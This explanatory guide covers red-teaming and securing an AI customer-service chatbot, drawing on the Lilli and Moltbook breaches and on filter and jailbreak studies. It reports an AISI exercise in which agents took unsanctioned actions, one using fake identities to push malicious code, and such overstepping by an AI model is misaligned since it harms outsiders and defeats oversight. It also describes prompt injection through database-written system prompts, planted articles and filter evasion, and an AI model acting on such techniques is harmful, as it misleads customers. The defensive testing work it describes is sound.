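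CodeWall says it emailed McKinsey on 1 March. By its account, McKinsey replied on 2 March and the same day closed all the open endpoints, took a development system offline and blocked the public documentation. CodeWall published its article on 9 March. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, confirmed that a researcher had alerted the firm to a vulnerability and that the firm had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation with an outside forensics company had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

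The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* cites an unnamed person close to McKinsey, who said the warning came at the end of February and disputed the danger to the firm's files.

| Subject | CodeWall's claim | McKinsey's response | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | SQL injection through an endpoint without a login | Confirmed a vulnerability but did not describe it | The exact requests, which CodeWall did not publish |
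| Chats | 46.5 million messages accessible in plain text | No evidence of access to client data | How many messages the agent retrieved |
| Files | 728,000 files, with names and download addresses | The unnamed person said the firm kept the files separately and they were "never at risk" | Whether the addresses would have opened the files |
| Accounts | 57,000 user accounts | No figure in its statement | Whether the agent read the records or only counted them |
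| System prompts | Writable through the same fault | No mention in its statement | Whether a change would have reached users |

Both companies may be right. Kiledjian points out that CodeWall's article mixes up what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied, and includes no screenshots or other proof. McKinsey's denial covers access to client data but doesn't address whether the agent read employees' own records. CodeWall says it read individual employees' search histories by combining the SQL injection with a missing ownership check. Neither company is neutral, since CodeWall had a product to promote and McKinsey had clients to reassure.

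CodeWall reported finding 95 configurations, including system prompts, across 12 types of model. It said separately that Lilli's system prompts were in the database its agent could write to. Several later accounts refer to "95 writable system prompts", but the 95 configurations may not all have been separate system prompts. Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, uses the phrase in a comment in The Stack, and Choda (2026) uses a similar one in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any of the configurations.

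The order in which the protections failed matters more to a tester than the disputed numbers. First, the endpoint should have required a login, which would have kept strangers away from the faulty code. Second, the code should have rejected unknown field names. Third, the program that saved searches did not need permission to change system prompts. Choda recommends giving each part of a product its own database account with only the permissions it needs. The shop's account for saving searches could then add a search but do nothing else.

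But the case is a poor model for running a test. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's disclosure policy amounted to permission. Kiledjian doubts the policy covered the production system, and says such a policy doesn't give blanket permission to explore a production database. The shop's testers have a written scope, so they should prove a fault like this on the staging copy and stop once they reach the first invented record.

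### Limits on use and cost

The shop's customers share a server, and their use goes on one bill from the AI company, so one customer's excessive use affects everyone. The testers have already checked whether each route has a rate limit, and they should now find out what the limit counts.

A limit on requests may not limit cost, because a customer can stay within 60 requests a minute and still send very long prompts or set off a long series of tool calls. The shop therefore needs a maximum length for the whole prompt and for the answer, a maximum number of tool calls per message, and a daily budget for each account. The tester can ask the developers to lower these limits on the staging copy, which makes testing them cost less than reaching the real limits.

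Rate limits on each account are also less effective when people can easily open more accounts. Suppose the shop failed to check who owns an order, and an attacker wanted to try 200,000 order numbers. At 60 requests a minute, this would take about 56 hours with one account, which gives the shop time to notice, but only about 33 minutes with 100 accounts. The tester should therefore see how many accounts she can register before something stops her, and the shop should also limit total order lookups across all accounts.

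### Moltbook's database key

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no limit on registering agents when it became popular in January 2026. It displayed 1.5 million registered agents, but *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reported only about 17,000 human owners behind them. Wiz had found a much more serious fault within minutes of browsing the site.

The code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. The key was supposed to be public, though testers often report such keys as leaks. Moltbook used Supabase, a database service that lets web pages contact the database directly, and the key identifies which database to contact. Row-level security protects the data through rules in the database that determine which rows each user may read or change. For example, a shop might let a customer read an order only if the customer number in that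 row matches her login.

Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave access to everything. Wiz could read the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other services. An attacker could have used the tokens to take over any account.

If Moltbook had only hidden the key, an attacker could still have found it by watching the requests the page sent. A tester who finds a database key in a web page should check what data it gives access to before she reports it. She can make a request with the key alone, then with each test account, and compare the rows that come back. But a secret key that bypasses the access rules should never be in a page, and the shop would have to replace it at once.

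She should also test reading and writing separately. Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and by 00:13 Moltbook had blocked access to seven tables in two repairs. At 00:31, Wiz found that anyone could still change existing posts and proved it by replacing the text of one with a harmless message. Moltbook blocked that at 00:44. Wiz then found more exposed tables, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00. A tester who checked only whether the private data was still readable would have declared the problem solved too early.

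The ability to change posts is especially dangerous on Moltbook because its readers are agents. A connected agent adds posts to its prompt, so an instruction planted in a post can work as prompt injection, and an agent with access to its owner's email could carry out the instruction there. Tenable's *Undercover on Moltbook* warns that connecting an agent to the site creates this risk even without the database fault, since anyone can publish a post. The fault also let an attacker rewrite popular posts under the names of accounts that other agents' owners might trust. Wiz demonstrated the edit but did not test whether any agent would obey a planted instruction.

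### How a database fault changes the model's answers

An attacker who can write to a web shop's database may change prices or delete orders. If the shop has a chatbot, the attacker may also be able to change what the model reads, including its system prompt, and then doesn't need a jailbreak. The model follows a false system prompt as readily as a genuine one because it receives both as the operator's instructions.

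| What the attacker changes | Whose answers change | What the shop must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Every customer's | Restore an approved version |
| Help article | Customers whose questions retrieve it | Correct the article and the search system's copy |
| Stored conversation or memory | The customer it belongs to, each time the server uses it | Find and remove every altered record |
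| Tool settings | Every customer who causes the model to use the tool | Restore the settings and review past tool calls |

Suppose an attacker adds one sentence to the system prompt, telling the chatbot to direct refund requests to a web address he controls. All the filters and permission checks still work, and customers have no reason to doubt the answer because it appears under the shop's name. An altered help article reaches fewer people but may be harder to notice, because staff who test the chatbot with other questions won't see it.

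Storing conversations on the server stops customers from forging their own history, but a flaw that lets someone write to the database would let them forge any customer's history. The shop can protect the stored messages with the same tags that detect edits on a customer's device, as long as the database account can't read the secret key.

Testers can check each store on the staging copy with an invented word. Using an account that should have read-only access, a tester tries to add the word to the system prompt, an article and another customer's stored chat. If any change succeeds, the tester asks the chatbot a question that should prompt it to use the word. If the word appears in the answer, the shop has evidence that an unauthorised change to the database can reach a customer.

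The tester should also submit articles through the manufacturers' upload page, as a real attacker would. OWASP AI Exchange advises confirming that the search system retrieves the planted text before testing whether the model acts on it. If the article never appears in the search results, the chatbot's good behaviour is not evidence that it resists prompt injection. She should also plant the text in lower-ranked articles, because the search system may still pass some of them to the model. She can label her article as the shop's own work to test whether the chatbot gives it more weight.

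Many companies keep their prompts in a database so that a customer-service manager can correct a sentence without waiting for a software release. The shop can allow this without letting the chat server change prompts. The chat server's database account could only read them. The manager would edit them through a separate page with its own login, and a second person would approve each change. Choda also recommends keeping old versions, and hashing or signing the prompts so that the server can detect a change. A hash, a short fingerprint of the text, helps only if the shop keeps it outside the database, since an attacker who can replace the prompt could otherwise replace the hash too.

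CodeWall claimed that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers that too absolute, because some companies record every change to their databases and keep earlier versions of their settings. The shop can test whether it would notice such a change by having a tester alter one word of the system prompt on a staging copy with the same monitoring as the live system, and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

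## Assessing products that rely on guardrails

The shop's server can use permission checks to withhold another customer's order, whatever the model writes. These checks can't determine whether a sentence is true or safe, so the shop has only guardrails to stop the chatbot from inventing a refund policy or giving dangerous advice about a heater. The testers need to find out how much protection those guardrails give.

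### What each guardrail can see

A guardrail can judge only the text that reaches it. The common kinds examine different parts of an exchange, so they miss different things.

| Guardrail | What it examines in the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The customer's newest message | Help articles, earlier turns and whatever the model writes next |
| Output filter | The chatbot's answer | The question that gives the answer its meaning |
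| System-prompt rule | The whole prompt, because the model reads the rule along with everything else | Nothing in the prompt, but the model may not follow the rule |
| Action check | A tool call that the model proposes | Harm done by words alone |

Some action checks are fixed rules, like the ownership check on the order-lookup tool. Others use a second model to judge whether a tool call fits the customer's request, and only these count as guardrails here.

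The output filter can fail without any attacker. Suppose a customer asks whether she can dry towels on her new heater overnight, and the chatbot answers, "Yes, that's fine." If the filter checks only the answer, nothing in it would trigger a block.

Attackers can exploit the same gap deliberately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes two methods that worked against an earlier pair of the company's filters. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking material, which the input filter let through, and the model then pieced the request together. Others got the model to answer in substitute words that made sense only when read with the question.

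Anthropic's team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the question and answer together as the model writes. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often per attempt, though it cost 50% more to run. The shop could make a similar change by sending its output filter the customer's question along with the answer.

### Four stages of testing

Attacking the finished product shows whether it fails, but not which layer should have stopped the attack. Testers can find that out by attacking the bare model first and then adding the guardrails.

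| Stage | What the testers do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model alone | Send harmful requests with the shop's system prompt and filters off | A developer key and the AI company's permission |
| 2. Each guardrail alone | Give one guardrail at a time harmful and harmless examples | A staging copy with a switch for each guardrail, plus its scores and logs |
| 3. Full product | Send the same examples down every route | Ordinary test accounts and the live configuration |
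| 4. Adaptive attack | Study the defences and revise each attempt after the last one fails | The guardrails' design, feedback from them and several days |

**Model alone.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run without the filters that protect OpenAI's products. OpenAI notes that these tests measure only one layer of its defences. The shop may not be able to remove every filter, because the AI company can apply some that the shop can't turn off. In that case the testers are measuring the rented service, and should label the result that way.

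Switching off a developer's own filters takes the developer's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has this kind of access as a trusted testing partner. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in July in which it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. The models had open internet access, and AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse for hacking, because they would have hidden some of what the models could do.

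In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The public can't use the models in this configuration, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for any product. It also doesn't show how much the filters would have prevented, because measuring that would take matching runs with the filters on. The incident shows that tests with filters off need the strictest containment. AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic only after the agents had acted, and the institute is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions in real time. Simulations are another way to protect outsiders. In September,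 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. When the shop turns off its filters, it should connect the chatbot only to a fake order database and block every other connection.

In this stage, the testers assess each guardrail alone. They can test a filter without the model by sending it messages already sorted into harmful and harmless, then counting the harmful ones it misses and the harmless ones it flags. OWASP AI Exchange recommends first confirming that a control works under normal conditions, because testers could otherwise mistake a filter that never worked for one that an attacker defeated. Testing system-prompt rules does require the model, so the testers add the system prompt with the filters still off and compare the results with those from the first stage. To test an action check, they write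 the tool calls themselves.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of an earlier Anthropic system by replaying a sample of prompts from a red-team exercise. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this to about 14%. An input filter cut it to 2%, and an output filter to 0.5%.

The output filter was worth more than 1.5 percentage points. The researchers added it last, so that figure excludes attempts that both filters would have caught. The shop needs to know what its output filter can do alone, because the parcel company's customers reach the model without passing the input filter. The 16% is also unusually low for a model without safety training. The researchers think this is because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so the answers contained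 less of the harmful material.

Testers should assess the full product, because parts that work separately can fail when developers connect them. During the same exercise, the output filter flagged an answer, but a fault in the surrounding software let the tester receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. The resulting report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. The shop's testers should check what reaches the customer's device after a block, and whether the blocked text stays in the stored conversation.

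### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, but a real attacker can find out how the defence works and design a new attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested what difference this makes by attacking 12 published defences. Most of these were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

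For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a batch of attacks, scored how close each one came to succeeding, and used the best to produce the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that relied on careful arrangement of the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate of attacks rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks got past three of the four filters tested over 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

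Keeping a defence's design secret gave limited protection. One defence ran the model a second time with a hidden prompt and compared the tool calls from both runs. Attackers who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those with full knowledge of it.

These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. The program that attacked the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which the shop's customers never see. But the human attackers had only limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every scenario they tried. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of those scenarios.

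Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not solve the problem. They still consider filters worthwhile because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. They recommend giving human testers full details of the defences. For the shop, that means showing its testers the filter's settings and telling them which layer blocked each attempt. OWASP AI Exchange suggests a cheaper first step: repeating known attacks with synonyms or with different formatting or encodings. A filter that fails this test has probably learned particular phrases, and the shop can leave the more expensive human testing until later.

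Models have improved since that study. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the company's automated attempts at prompt injection through outside content, up from 96.23%. About one attempt in 476 still succeeded. OpenAI also used automated attackers of this type in training, so an attacker with different methods might succeed more often.

### The strongest evidence for filters

The best case for relying on filters comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model generates many examples of each kind, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples.

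Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No one succeeded, although some got answers to several of the questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which few customers would have tolerated.

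Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the paper, reports that an improved version of the filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This version was far more practical, adding 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary conversations refused and 23.7% to the computing cost.

Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. They had an advantage over a real attacker, because an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated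 users who kept triggering them.

Cunningham and colleagues report the next three designs alongside a version of the original. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Share of real traffic refused | Cost of filtering (original = 100) |
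|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The two-stage design saves money by checking every exchange with a small classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal signals the guarded model already produces, so this check adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

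Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. A single discovery is weak evidence for ranking the designs. If discoveries occur at random, the true rate could be more than five times the observed one in 198,000 attempts, which would be worse than the rate measured for the original filters. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the exercises. The fall in cost is much more certain because it doesn't depend on rare events.

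Other attackers have done better than the bounty hunters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Which evidence applies to the shop

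Nasr's attackers usually succeeded and Anthropic's usually failed, partly because they had different goals. Many of Nasr's attacks only had to make a model take one wrong action, while Anthropic's participants needed a single method that produced detailed answers to a whole set of questions. Disguising a request can also make the answer worse, which matters to an attacker who needs accurate instructions for a weapon but not to one who only needs the model to make a tool call. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a test of difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

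The filters also differed. At least three of the four that Nasr's team attacked were small classifiers trained on known attacks, while Anthropic trained larger models on a huge range of generated examples. Anthropic could also separate harmful requests from innocent ones more easily, since few customers have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent. Prompt injection is harder to separate because it can look like ordinary business text. A sentence in a manual that tells the reader to contact a certain address may be a genuine instruction or an attack, and a filter strict enough to catch every attack would also block genuine manuals.

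Most of the shop's worries are closer to the second kind. Anthropic's results are good evidence about weapons questions on a model that has those filters, but they provide little evidence about whether the shop's own filter can recognise an invented refund policy.

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers LLMs "inherently confusable". He therefore puts more weight on fixed limits to what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

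He is especially wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries before an attack works. For the shop, a customer account with 30 "not found" results in an hour deserves attention even though every check worked.

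### How repeated attempts add up

A low failure rate can still give a patient attacker a good chance. Suppose the rented model gives a harmful answer on 10% of attempts and the output filter catches 95% of those answers. The product then fails on 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attempts. If every attempt has the same chance q of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

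- P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Attempts | With the filter (q = 0.5%) | Without the filter (q = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 88% |
| 200 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 460 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

The right-hand column applies to any route without the filter, such as the shop's old chat API. An attacker who finds that route has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, however well the filter works on the web page.

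On the filtered routes, an attacker sending 60 messages a minute can make 460 attempts in less than eight minutes. The shop can greatly reduce his chance of success by suspending an account after the filter has blocked three answers. He then succeeds only if the filter misses a harmful answer before it has blocked three, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, however long he keeps trying. With ten accounts his chance rises to 79%, so this works only if the shop also makes it hard to open accounts in bulk.

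### When attempts aren't independent

The 0.5% is correct only if the testers measured the 95% on answers that had already got past the model's safety training. Testers often use a general list of harmful examples instead, but the requests that get past the model may be better disguised, and so harder for the filter to catch. If the filter catches only 60% of them, the product fails on 4% of attempts, and an attacker with 20 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

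A second filter that also caught 95% and made its mistakes independently would reduce the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.025%. But two filters with similar designs and training may miss the same things. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from red-team exercises and found that two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the linear probe agreed with the larger classifier.

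The probe uses signals inside the guarded model, which the separate classifiers can't access. Pairing the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, and cost less. The shop should therefore choose a second filter that checks something the first one doesn't, and measure how many attacks it catches that the first one missed.

Repeated attempts may also depend on each other. If one of 200 wordings of an attack always works and the rest never do, a tester who tries each once will report a failure rate of 0.5%. An attacker who repeats a failing wording 20 times will still fail, but anyone who has read the working one on a forum will succeed at once. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be better than their first. Testers should report results for each wording as well as the average, because one wording that works every time is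 a much more urgent problem than 200 that each work occasionally.

### What a clean result proves

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A product that fails 1% of the time would still pass about 5% of such tests, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

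If n independent attempts all fail to bypass the guardrail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the bypass rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no bypasses. Sending ten prompts 30 times each doesn't count as 300 independent attempts, because the results are little help in predicting how the guardrail would handle an eleventh prompt. The limit also applies only to attacks like those tested, and an adaptive attacker will look for others.

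The number of successes depends on who judges them. Large tests usually use another model as the judge, and it can also make mistakes. In Sharma's exercise, some of the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points but were of little use. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. The shop's customer-service manager should read every answer that the grader marks as a success, and a sample of the others.

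### Counting false alarms

A filter that blocks everything would pass every attack test, so OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with harmless input too. The results can be surprising when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- False alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000
- Share of flagged requests that are harmful = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

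More than 99% of blocked customers have done nothing wrong. If a member of staff spent one minute on each flagged request, they would find 95 attacks in about 168 hours of review. The same filter looks excellent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, because about 99% of its flags would be correct.

Anthropic's production version blocked 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. That is much more manageable, but Anthropic measured it on its own customers. The shop should measure false alarms on its own past chats, with personal details removed, and look separately at the topics closest to the forbidden ones, because a filter that raises few false alarms overall might still block most questions about cleaning products.

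The shop can also respond to a flag without blocking the customer. It could send the exchange to a slower, more accurate filter, as Anthropic does, or ask the customer to wait for a member of staff. The testers should then measure the whole process, including how often the second check lets an attack through.

### When a guardrail may be the only defence

A guardrail-only defence can be reasonable if all of these are true:

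- The shop could tolerate the harm if an attack succeeded tomorrow, and again next week.
- The harm lies in the meaning of the words, so no fixed rule could prevent it.
- Staff would notice a failure and could put it right.
- The guardrail covers every route, and people who knew how it worked have attacked it.

If a single successful attack would do serious harm and the server already has the data to prevent it, the server must make that harm impossible. The server has records of who owns an order and how much a customer paid, so neither should be left to a model's judgement. This holds even when the attack success rate is low, because a fixed check takes little effort to add and repeated attempts don't make it less reliable.

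| Possible harm | Main defence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rude poem under the shop's name | Guardrails | Embarrassing, but the customer could have written it herself |
| Another customer's address | Server check | The server knows who owns the order, and nobody can take back a leaked address |
| Refund larger than the purchase | Server check | The server knows what the customer paid |
| Invented refund policy | Guardrails, with the official policy shown beside the answer | The shop can correct the mistake and honour a few promises |
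| Dangerous advice about a heater | Approved text chosen by the server | One wrong answer could cause a fire |

The heater is the difficult case, because the harm is serious and no fixed rule can recognise bad advice. David C argues that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The shop can keep its chatbot but stop using the model for safety advice. When a customer selects a product and asks for safety information, the server can show the manufacturer's approved instructions word for word. Customers will still type safety questions into the chat, so the filters should direct them to those instructions, and the testers should check how many of these questions the model still answers itself.

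An AI company can't always remove the task, since a general-purpose model may already contain dangerous knowledge. Its filters may then be the last barrier between users and that knowledge. Anthropic recommends combining its classifiers with other defences. A company can also watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and offer the riskiest abilities only to vetted customers. If testers who adapt their attacks still get through, and one success could help someone build a weapon, the company should keep that ability out of the public product.

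## Rating and reporting easily reached weaknesses

The shop's testers finish the exercise with a long list of faults, many of which they found using only a browser and an ordinary account. A direct API call avoids the rate limit, the old chat API has no output filter, and the chatbot recites its system prompt to customers who ask. Each of these faults is on a trivially reachable surface, meaning a point that someone can reach without special skill, using a browser's own tools or a simple HTTP client and at most an ordinary account. The shop's managers may wonder whether faults this simple belong in a report on AI security.

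### What simple findings add

Simple findings can reveal the easiest way to attack a product. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that use a model's internal mathematics. They cite a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a machine-learning phishing filter. The attackers used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. CodeWall's attack on McKinsey's Lilli cost only about $20 in model use, according to The Stack.

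An easy step matters only if it leads to harm. A customer can easily bypass the web page's 500-character limit, but she gains nothing if the server rejects her message. The testers should therefore describe the whole path from the first request to the harm, and estimate how much effort and money an attacker would need to complete it.

An easily found route can also make a carefully measured success rate misleading. Take the chatbot's failure rates of 0.5% on the web page and 10% through the old chat API. If 2% of requests use the old API, the average over all traffic is about 0.7%. But an attacker can choose his route, so the relevant rate for a deliberate attack is the highest one:

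- q = max(q₁, q₂, …, qₖ)

Here qᵢ is the success rate on route i, and q is 10%. OpenAI had a similar problem with its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI found configuration faults that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A success rate measured with moderation working would not have applied to that content. If every route has the same safeguards, though, the web page's rate is a fair estimate for all of them.

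Testers can also use direct requests to find safeguards that exist only on the customer's device. This matters if someone relies on them. A character limit that just keeps messages tidy can stay in the web page, but a rate limit that the finance manager relies on to control the AI bill should be enforced on the server. A developer could often identify these controls by reading the code for ten minutes, so the shop should ask one to do so before the exercise and have the testers check the answer.

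### The attack on ChatGPT Agent

Simple software faults can also become more dangerous when an attacker combines them with a fault in the model. The best-documented example comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests advanced AI. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for its user.

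CAISI found two software vulnerabilities. Its testers first thought other security measures would stop an attacker from using either one. They then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about 50% of the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day.

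These details come from OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration and refers readers to OpenAI's account, but gives no success rate or repair time. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the 50% success rate is based on.

The case is good evidence that software and model faults can combine, but not that such attacks are easy. CAISI had early access to the product and experts in both fields, and OpenAI says a real attacker would have needed to be sophisticated. CAISI's first assessment was wrong, so before the shop's testers dismiss a software fault as harmless, they should ask what an attacker who also controlled the model's output could do with it.

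### When to leave a finding out

The entry for the missing rate limit can be short if the shop's developers already know about it and a named person has accepted the risk in writing, understanding what the fault now exposes. But suppose a manager accepted it before the shop added the chatbot, when extra requests cost almost nothing. She needs to decide again, because each extra request now adds to the shop's bill from the AI company.

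One team may not know about a vulnerability that another team has already found. Sinha and colleagues describe one that let researchers extract training data from models. OpenAI fixed it after the researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Others would leave ordinary software faults to a penetration test. People made this argument about Lilli, which CodeWall reported entering through SQL injection at an endpoint that required no login. Rajat Rai, the security director who commented in The Stack, wrote that this "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, also considers it mainly a failure of application security.

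Both men still thought the AI made the possible damage worse, because an attacker who can write to the database may also be able to rewrite the chatbot's prompts. Rai argued that traditional security frameworks have no category for this risk. The two largely agree about what happened, and their disagreement over whether to call it an AI failure matters mainly for deciding who should test for such faults.

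The shop can decide where to report a fault by imagining the product without its chatbot. If the fault would do the same harm, like one on the password-change page, it belongs in the penetration test. If the chatbot makes the harm possible or worse, the AI report should include it. Lilli's database fault belongs in both reports because it affected files that would have been sensitive without a chatbot and system prompts that would have had no purpose without one. Listing a fault in both is a minor nuisance if one person owns the repair. It is much worse for a fault to go unreported because each team assumes the other has reported it.

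Simple findings can also make a report too long to be useful. A tester who collects 30 wordings that produce off-topic answers could fill 30 pages with them. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an AI weakness with no known fix as a class and each specific attack as an example of it, so the shop's testers can report one finding with 30 examples. They can also group server faults that have the same fix into one finding, and put minor findings in an appendix.

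The last objection is that some findings reveal nothing secret. This is fair for a system prompt that contains no passwords, personal data or confidential plans, as long as no safeguard depends on keeping the prompt secret. The testers should still record that they could read it, because it may help an attacker plan, but the shop needn't hurry to hide it.

### Six factors in a rating

A severity rating helps the shop decide what to repair first. The testers can base it on six factors.

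| Factor | Question | What makes the finding more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | What must an attacker have before he starts? | An ordinary account is enough, or he needs none |
| Skill | What must he know? | He can follow simple instructions |
| Repeatability | How often does the attack work? | It works every time |
| People affected | How many people can one attacker harm? | The number grows with each request |
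| Reversibility | Can the shop undo the harm? | Nobody can undo it |
| Detectability | Would the shop notice in time to act? | The attack looks like normal use |

The testers should first judge how bad a successful attack would be, based on how many people it would affect and whether the shop could undo the harm. They should then judge how likely one is, based on the access and skill it requires and how reliably it can be repeated. They can lower the rating if the shop has demonstrated that it would notice an attack and stop it in time.

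Detection can make a jailbreak harder to develop. In its work with OpenAI, AISI found that inventing a universal jailbreak eventually took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans so that the testers could continue, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

Low repeatability is a weaker reason to lower a rating. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a competition in which just over 60,000 of 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks (about 3%) succeeded. When the organisers tested 19 models with a selection of these attacks, nearly all the agents broke their rules within 10 to 100 queries for most of the behaviours tested. OWASP AI Exchange also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it is rare. It tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test, so a method that took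 an expert a week to invent may take little skill to use once someone publishes it.

Researchers sometimes rate other qualities. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which experts score each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Breadth measures how easily similar wording triggers the fault, which the shop can consider under repeatability. Novelty helps researchers looking for unknown problems, but the shop should ignore it because an old fault can leak a customer's address as easily as a new one.

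### Where CVSS fits badly

Security teams usually rate software faults with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how an attacker reaches a fault, how difficult the attack is, what permissions it requires, and whether it needs a user's help. The score also reflects the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data and systems remain correct) and availability.

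FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, says in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity, not risk. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes base scores but doesn't adjust them for a particular organisation, so the shop would have to do that itself.

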